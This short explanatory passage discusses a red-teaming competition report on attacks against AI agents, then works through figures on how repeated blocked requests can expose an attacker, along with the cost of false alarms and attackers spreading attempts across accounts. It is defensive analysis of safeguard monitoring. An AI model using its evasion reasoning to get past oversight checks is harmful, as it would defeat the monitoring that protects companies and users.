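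CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a more recent way to find new attacks on agents. CAISI, the UK institute, Gray Swan and several AI laboratories used data from a public contest, so the attacks came from many people instead of one small team.

As with the email assistant, blocked attempts can reveal an attacker. In the worked example, each harmful request has a 19% chance of getting past both checks, so an attacker would be blocked about four times on average before succeeding. An ordinary user has a 0.05% chance of a false alarm on each request. If those false alarms were independent, the chance of three or more in 20 requests would be about one in seven million.

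A company could learn much more from three blocked requests on one account than from a single block. But a biologist who asks about viruses all day could set off several false alarms for the same reason, so staff would need to look at the requests before closing the account. An attacker can also spread attempts over many accounts, and the company would then have to link them.
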